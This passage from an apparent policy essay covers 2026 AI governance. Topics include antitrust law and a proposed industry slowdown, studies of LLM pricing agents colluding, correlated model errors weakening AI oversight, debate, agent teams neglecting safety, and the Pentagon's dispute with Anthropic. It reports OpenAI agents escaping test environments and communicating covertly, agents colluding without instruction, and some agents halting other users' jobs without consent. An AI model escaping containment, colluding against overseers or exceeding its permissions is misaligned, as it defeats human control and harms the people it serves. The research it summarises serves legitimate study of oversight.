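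Outsiders learned how the agents had communicated with each other from the independent investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, not from a competitor. But competitors can still use an incident once they know about it. Amodei, whose company competes directly with OpenAI, cited the breach in his September essay as one reason for slowing down. He proposed limits on every leading company, including his own, rather than using the breach to argue that OpenAI in particular needed restraining.

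That may have been fair-minded, since Anthropic runs similar agents. It also fits the pattern of the paint factories, because a company that fears an incident of its own gains less from demanding a harsh penalty for another company's.

### From a staff petition to a lawsuit

The breach came in the same month as *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement asking the US government to help develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. A copy of the statement from 28 July lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic was heavily overrepresented, with 533 signatories, while OpenAI had 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Support extended to senior staff, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief science officer.

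"Pacing" can mean several things. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after the statement, defines it as moderating when AI systems above a chosen level of capability are developed, nationally or worldwide. Companies could then keep selling and improving weaker systems.

On Saturday 12 September, the leaders of four rival companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. Berkowitz gives the sequence, in Eastern time:

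- At 10 a.m., Amodei published his essay.
- About an hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right."
- At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier.
- At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

The companies had political reasons to act together. Legislators were pressing for new rules before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. A voluntary slowdown might have looked much better to them than a ban.

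ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also called Amodei's plan for embedded outside evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would adopt it. It also describes Amodei's ladder of possible international agreements. The lowest rung is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next is shared tests before release, and the highest is a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

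Amodei had written that some safety conversations between the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the US government. On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

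On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. They allege in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and they ask for an injunction and three times their damages.

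Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". On the weekend after the subscribers filed their suit, OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test environment again. OpenAI disclosed the escape itself and paused training for the second time, Fortune reported, and a company can pause in this way without an agreement with anyone else.

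### What happened after September

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for legal protection. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce federal antitrust law, doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

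That second article describes a broad exemption that would let the companies coordinate a slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations. A waiver for talking about safety tests would not by itself permit companies to agree on when to stop building better models.

The companies have since focused on working out what they would limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. It predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every leading developer to agree on one of them.

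In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text during the first stage of training. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its loss is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39, and if that probability improves to one in three, the loss falls to about 1.10.

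Pachocki also published OpenAI's own loss figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, and thanks the company for accepting a real disadvantage. Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve. Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had both signed the July statement, and they were now giving each other's companies information that AI developers usually keep secret.

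Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss describes a model only as it is after the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, and loss does not capture that improvement. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its model much more capable.

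Anthropic has proposed other measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company warns that these numbers would change if developers began to coordinate their pace. By early December the companies had published useful data and made some individual commitments, but had not announced a shared limit.

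### When an agreement between competitors is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means the companies can't defend them by showing that they had good reasons.

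Felstead explains that a coordinated pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. The danger depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The versions that Felstead compares carry very different risks:

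| Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company, for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Competitors can carry on |
| An auditor that each company hires under a separate contract | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work | The companies have to accept the same auditor |
| The companies, under a formal agreement | High, and possibly illegal per se | The terms that make it binding also prove that it exists |
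| The law | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass one |

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider that argument, because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

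AI differs from that case because a catastrophe could harm people who never use AI and have no say in what its customers buy, whereas an engineer's client can at least choose to pay more for careful work. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test.

### The subscribers' case

The subscribers in *Buist* argue that an agreement among the main rivals to progress more slowly than they would under competition must harm consumers, because people get less for the price of a subscription. They object to the companies going ahead without regulation or an exemption, but not to the companies asking for either one, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

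They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. According to Stan, their complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

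The public replies alone are weak evidence of an agreement. "Dario is right" commits Musk to nothing, and Hassabis expressly left the details open. Competitors may also lawfully reach the same conclusion separately. The weeks of private talks that Lehane confirmed could be stronger evidence, depending on what the companies discussed. Exchanging methods for testing a model would resemble the carmakers' work on filler openings, while exchanging future release dates would resemble their work on tank sizes.

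Such a suit can be expensive even if each customer loses little. If a slowdown took $1 a month off the value of a subscription, ten million subscribers would lose $120 million in a year, and tripled damages would be $360 million. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to avoid the talks, even if they expected to win.

The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warned that AI could escape human control if the most powerful companies governed its safety through private, self-serving agreements. Amodei shares the fear of losing control, but he and Rowley draw opposite conclusions about whether competitors should talk to each other.

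### Capture, and the companies' answer

The subscribers object to companies making a deal without the government, whereas David Sacks accused the companies of wanting regulatory capture, which would mean using the government against smaller competitors. A compulsory $5 million audit would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue, but it could put a start-up that had raised $10 million out of business. A rule can therefore protect both the public and the market leaders, which makes the companies' motives hard to judge.

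Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they too want a way to structure safety talks until the US government takes the lead.

The companies' best answer is that competition cannot make them account for risks to people outside the market. Customers who want the most capable model buy from whoever supplies it first, so a company that slows down alone loses them to a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic could each lawfully take up Sacks's dare to slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model. But if each made its delay conditional on the other's, they would be moving towards the kind of agreement the subscribers are suing over.

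That argument supports some form of coordination, but not necessarily an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies.

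The agencies already have a procedure for this. Companies can describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. One of the specialists who favoured such letters warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, because the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to prevent the dangers themselves. Even with a favourable letter, subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue.

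### Telling restraint from collusion

An agreement among rivals to hold back for the sake of safety can look just like collusion. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who benefits, who verifies the agreement and who may leave it.

The carmakers agreed on a maximum level of cleanliness, which saved them money and left other people breathing dirtier air. A safety agreement should set a minimum level of care that every member is free to exceed. A slowdown does this for safety, but it also caps capability, which may hurt customers.

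The companies could gain from an agreement to spend less on racing each other even if it made nobody safer. Suppose four companies each earn 15 a year and spend 10 on racing, which leaves a profit of 5. If they all agree to spend only 7 and keep the same customers, each makes a profit of 8. If the agreement also required them to spend the other 3 on safety research, their profits would stay at 5. A company that still wanted the agreement on those terms would be more believable when it said it cared about safety, although the leader might want it just to preserve its lead.

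The carmakers verified their deal by telling each other how much fluid their cars would use. Nobody outside the meetings could see that information or object to it. AI companies that inspected each other's training plans would have the same opportunity to collude, because the data they used to confirm that a competitor had slowed down would also let them judge how hard they needed to compete.

An outside overseer could examine each company and tell the others only whether it had complied. Publishing the data for everyone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their loss curves, at least lets regulators and customers see what competitors see. But published figures still need checking. Much of the evidence Anthropic showed METR had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what it meant.

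A cartel member that breaks the cartel's agreement usually helps the public, for example by cutting its prices or cleaning its exhaust better, so competition law encourages members to leave and rewards them for confessing. But a company that abandons a safety agreement may endanger everyone, so the right to leave one needs limits. If the agreement punished every departure, whatever the reason, it would be hard to end a slowdown that had become comfortable for its members.

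Arms control offers a compromise. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either the United States or the Soviet Union withdraw if it gave six months' notice and stated its reasons, and the United States did so in 2002. An AI company leaving an agreement with its rivals could similarly be required to announce its departure publicly and explain it to a regulator, which could then impose safety conditions directly. A member should always be free to report the others and to take more precautions than they do.

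| | The carmakers' agreement | A slowdown as AI companies proposed it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | The carmakers, at the expense of people exposed to the exhaust | The public if the danger is real, and perhaps the leading companies either way |
| Who verifies | The carmakers, in private | Outside evaluators, though the companies may choose them |
| Who may leave | Any member, and the first to confess escaped a fine | Not settled |

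Smaller developers could also be bound by an agreement they never joined and can't leave. If the four leading companies wrote the limits and a government applied them to everyone, a start-up would have to follow rules designed by its largest competitors. A public authority could reduce that danger by setting the limits itself, after hearing from the start-ups and from the people who would bear the risk.

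## Whether AI systems collude or make the same mistakes

The subscribers suing the AI companies have to show that competitors reached an agreement, but pricing software can keep prices high without one. Economists' experiments on such software are also relevant to whether AI systems meant to oppose each other might stop doing so without anyone telling them to.

### High prices without an agreement

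In an influential 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and three colleagues, simple learning programs set prices for two competing sellers in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and learned only from their own results, yet they ended up charging more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other retaliated by cutting its own, and then both returned to the high price.

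Such programs often need long training, whereas a language model needs only written instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) instructed each of two GPT-4 agents to maximise its owner's long-run profit, then had them compete for 300 rounds. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, although the instructions never mentioned coordination. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes how Fish and colleagues looked for the cause by rewinding finished runs, adding a concern about price wars to one agent's notes and running the market again. Prices rose, so notes of this kind probably helped keep them high.

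In those main experiments, both sellers used the same software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) mixed models from four companies, using the cheapest model each company offered. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. Under competition, each would charge 1.33 and make a profit of 0.08 per round. If all four charged the monopoly price of 2.05, each would make 0.20. But a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would make 0.34 and leave them with 0.08 each, so every seller is strongly tempted to undercut the others.

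Lee ran 20 markets of each kind and calculated how much of the extra monopoly profit the sellers captured by the end. These are six of the eleven combinations:

| Sellers | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

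The GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition because they charged so much that customers left. Once Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures, none differed significantly from the single-model markets of the models it contained. This includes the market with one of each model, although it looks far more competitive than the average single-model market, which captured 40%. Using several companies' models therefore doesn't dependably protect against high prices, at least in this market.

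Some of the apparent collusion looks more like habit than strategy. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. They adjusted their prices for about 30 rounds and then nearly stopped, after which they answered a rival's new price cut with one of their own only about one time in five. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers settled at their opening price of 3.00. This was so high that each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet in their notes the agents described a stable, cooperative arrangement.

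How a company sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Agents that saw their rival's past prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high when they played against copies of themselves. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and periodically chose a set of prices with probabilities attached drifted towards competitive prices. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the result doesn't show that hiding the rival's prices caused the difference, but it fits Drexler's expectation that agents with less information about each other will find it harder to collude.

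### What pricing games show about oversight

AI systems can collude without exchanging messages or being told to collude, so stopping them from talking to each other does not rule it out. The games also have most of the conditions that Drexler would remove. The same agents meet hundreds of times, can usually see what the others did, and keep notes from one round to the next.

But a pricing agent that keeps prices high is making money, as its owner asked, while a critic that keeps quiet about a flaw is failing at its only job. Nobody can infer from pricing agents how often critics will keep quiet, particularly if developers train critics by rewarding them for each real fault they find. Cheap models that get stuck at an unprofitable price are also weak evidence about the systems in Yudkowsky's argument, which are much cleverer than people and have aims of their own.

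Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, concluded that reading the reasoning agents write before they act is not enough by itself to detect collusion. Across the nine models they compared, how honestly a model described its reasoning did not correspond to how collusively it behaved.

### How researchers measure shared mistakes

Critics that have nothing to gain from colluding can still fail together if they make the same mistakes. The overlap in their mistakes is hard to measure because two accurate models will agree most of the time simply by both being right.

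Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a score that subtracts this expected agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each get 90 out of 100 four-option questions right. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both will pick the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so they should agree on about 81.3% by chance.

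| How the mistakes overlap | Observed agreement | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same ten questions, same wrong answers | 100% | 1 |
| Same ten questions, different wrong answers | 90% | 0.46 |
| Independent mistakes | 81.3% | 0 |
| No question that both get wrong | 80% | −0.07 |

The score distinguishes models that give the same wrong answers from models that give different wrong answers. This matters to an overseer who compares two models' answers to find questions that need a closer look, because the comparison only reveals a problem when the answers differ. The full version of the score also uses the probability that a model assigns to each option, so it can detect that two models were nearly undecided between the same two answers.

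Goel and colleagues compared the mistakes of 130 models, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. This weakens the case for relying on AI critics, because people will need them most when models have become too good for people to check.

### Whether different companies' models are different enough

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On another, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

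Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but on the first set of questions this effect was smaller than that of accuracy. Having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a typical increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. A Google model and one from a smaller company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

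Shared mistakes distort the results when one model grades another. A judge model that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct, which is why the judges in Kim and colleagues' study overrated models less accurate than themselves. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

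A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how overlapping judgments weaken a large group of models. Each of 20 employers interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all of them would have been 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Some of them were no doubt unsuitable, so not all of the gap reflects error, but the models' judgments were clearly not independent.

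Today's models are therefore probably not diverse enough to justify treating critics from different companies as independent, though such critics are more useful than copies of one model. However, both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and gave every model the same task. Drexler would give critics different jobs, and a model that looks for faults in a flood plan may notice things that it would overlook when writing one. The studies' figures also describe the chance that models choose the same wrong answer, whereas the calculation for a group of critics requires the chance that all of them miss a flaw.

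### Debate before a weaker judge

A designer can assign AI critics opposite sides instead of looking for critics that happen to differ. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had strong models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. A weaker model judging the debates chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

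Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks later that year, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate again helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed, and debate was often no better than letting the judge answer alone. Debate consistently worked better than having the judge listen to a single AI adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer.

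Debate thus seems to help most by giving the judge facts. The benefit is much less certain for the kind of judge Drexler and Yudkowsky have in mind, who may have all the facts and still be unable to follow the reasoning. These experiments also don't test for collusion, because the researchers told each debater which answer to defend. The results therefore can't show whether two debaters would expose each other if both did better by misleading the judge.

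### Teams in which nobody checks

Agents can also let a problem through because each treats it as someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A team had one agent as project manager and eight as programmers.

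The instructions set two goals that could not both be met. The software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

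Teams sacrificed safety more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for software written by teams than for software written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points with two slightly older models and 5 points or less with the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing a team on a different job.

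Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records to find out what went wrong. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the fault if they did notice. Averaged over the models, software built by single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases. The difference fell to 4 points after accounting for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed the fault and tried to fix it. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

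Several obvious remedies failed to help reliably:

- having programmers review each other's work, or giving each a dedicated reviewer
- telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system
- giving the team a group chat
- telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety

The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with power to change any part of the software, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Madison had noticed a similar loss of individual responsibility in Pennsylvania's executive committee.

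Each agent kept to its assigned part. The agents shared a goal but hid nothing, so this wasn't collusion. Drexler also wants agents to do narrow jobs with limited information, so his precautions against collusion could produce the same neglect unless some overseers can see the whole system. His design includes separate overseers, and the safety lead's success supports that choice over general mutual criticism. But if one lead has a blind spot or a hidden aim, the rest of the team may not make up for it. The study covered only Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

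### Agents that serve different people

Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams that worked for a single employer. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent its own user and made the users compete for resources such as computing time or a clinic's appointments. They tested five models in 77 scenarios and compared these teams with a single coordinator that served all the users.

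When researchers shared a computing budget, a Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could send each other messages and 7% if they couldn't. Larger groups did worse, partly because many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

Some agents did act against their rivals, but not to hold them to account. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work overall, but that didn't help the users whose jobs were stopped.

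In the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments on a day that was already full. Teams often failed to book them even when they had the necessary information. In one version, an agent on the team knew every relevant fact about 80% of the patients that Opus 5 missed. Clearer booking instructions raised the team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

A mechanical rule helped in another setting, where agents placed a group order or booking for several people. The agent placing the order often paid after receiving one user's request but before that request had entered its working text. Paliskara and colleagues blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the rule fixed 73% of the runs that had previously failed, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%.

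These agents had the divided interests that Madison wanted, but this led to neglect more often than restraint. That is only indirect evidence against relying on rivals, because nobody had asked the agents to expose misconduct or offered them a reward for doing so. A coordinator's better performance also doesn't show what would happen if the coordinator itself needed watching.

### Borrowing tools from cartel enforcement

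*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the tools people use against collusion into five groups and proposes a version of each for AI agents.

| Tool | Example among people | Version for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Lower an agent's reward, or remove its access to tools or to the market |
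| Leniency and whistleblowing | One of those truck makers revealed the cartel and paid nothing | Reward the first agent to report the others |
| Monitoring and auditing | Regulators screen electricity bids for suspicious patterns | Record agents' messages and actions, and audit some at random |
| Market design | A new French mobile operator pushed its rivals into offering cheaper plans | Add new agents, mix models or limit what agents see |
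| Governance | Agencies rotate staff so that they don't grow close to an industry | Keep overseers separate from developers, and rotate models and partners |

Sanctions have some of the clearest experimental support as a way to reduce collusion between AI agents. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that could divide a market between them, with 90 runs under each condition. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in half the runs. A written ban made no reliable difference, but a system that detected signs of coordination and imposed announced penalties cut severe collusion to 5.6% of runs.

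Garra found a similar pattern with pricing agents that used a DeepSeek model. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, sellers ended up 57% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24%, and a penalty that grew with past overcharging reduced it to 8%. Adding a third seller that picked random prices near the competitive level had the largest effect, pushing prices below that level. Each figure comes from only seven runs. The penalty also required Garra to know the competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

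The evidence on mixing models is less consistent. Idowu and colleagues cite research in which agents colluded less when there were more of them and they were more varied, but Lee found no dependable benefit from variety. Idowu and colleagues also describe a proposed leniency rule, under which a market's operator compensates the first agent to cut its price if the others retaliate. In theory, every agent then tries to cut its price first, and the operator never has to pay.

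Offering leniency to colluders who confess works only if they know they are colluding and have something to reveal. A pricing agent that has merely settled at a high price may have no agreement to confess. Idowu and colleagues also warn that monitors may mistake similar behaviour for coordination, since agents built from similar models can make the same choice without responding to each other. An agent rewarded for reporting collusion might accuse innocent rivals. A developer can also replace a penalised agent with a slightly altered copy that has a clean record.

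In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the whole system, so they could name a safety lead, dock every agent's profits or block a payment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that a company has this much control only over agents it runs itself. In a marketplace that several companies share, they have to agree on the rules and on who enforces them. On the open internet, a company's agents may deal with strangers' agents under no common authority, so nobody can appoint a safety lead or dock profits.

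## How AI companies and governments have checked each other

A national government has the kind of authority over AI companies that nobody has over agents on the open internet, but the companies control technology the government wants. In 2026 the United States government and Anthropic each used their power against the other, mostly in a dispute over what the military could do with Claude.

### From a contract to a blacklist

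In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human operator intervening.

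That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

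The law would not necessarily have prohibited the uses Anthropic feared. Pentagon policy permits autonomous weapons if commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and the Congressional Research Service noted in April that Congress had not legislated on the military's use of AI models. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any leading AI model in such weapons. Amodei told the Pentagon's negotiators that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

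Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had "many other vendors" who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to obtain Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an indispensable supplier.

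Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had previously applied that label only to foreign companies.

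OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the talks collapsing. Altman said the agreement respected the same two principles, but Nolan reports that OpenAI seemed to have accepted terms Anthropic had rejected. Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked.

Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company feared that the full set of penalties for refusing would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

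### Who should set the limits

The government's case starts from the fact that voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Such a supplier could create a risk without intending sabotage, because a commander might find during an operation that the model would not do what was required.

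Anthropic argued that it knew better than its customers what Claude could safely do. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with him, testified that Anthropic's leaders had once said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to the restrictions. If so, Anthropic would have had something closer to a veto than Amodei's account suggests.

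Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. They disagreed over whether a supplier may attach conditions to what it sells the military, and over how far the government may go beyond ending the contract if the supplier refuses its terms. Thayer would let a company decline, but Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. The argument from elections is strong on the first question, since a country's defence should not depend on a chief executive's continuing approval. It is weaker on the second, because a company has little freedom to decline the government's terms if the government can cripple it for doing so. Voters also learn less about a policy if its critics are afraid to speak.

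### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled on the first in San Francisco on 27 August. The Pentagon had justified that designation with a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court, the government backed away from much of that warning. Nobody disputed that once the military had installed a model, Anthropic could not see how people used it, change it or shut it down.

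Lin also pointed to the Pentagon's conduct. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael was still negotiating and wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Lin concluded that the government did not really fear sabotage and had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, violating the company's right to free speech. She struck down the designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

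This was accountability in Bovens's sense, because a forum with power over the outcome made the government explain itself and questioned the explanation, much of which did not hold up.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

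Much of the case concerned the meaning of "manipulate". The second law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that a supplier will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade group CCIA, the majority decided that manipulation requires no bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

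Party alone does not explain the judges' split. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) notes, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson.

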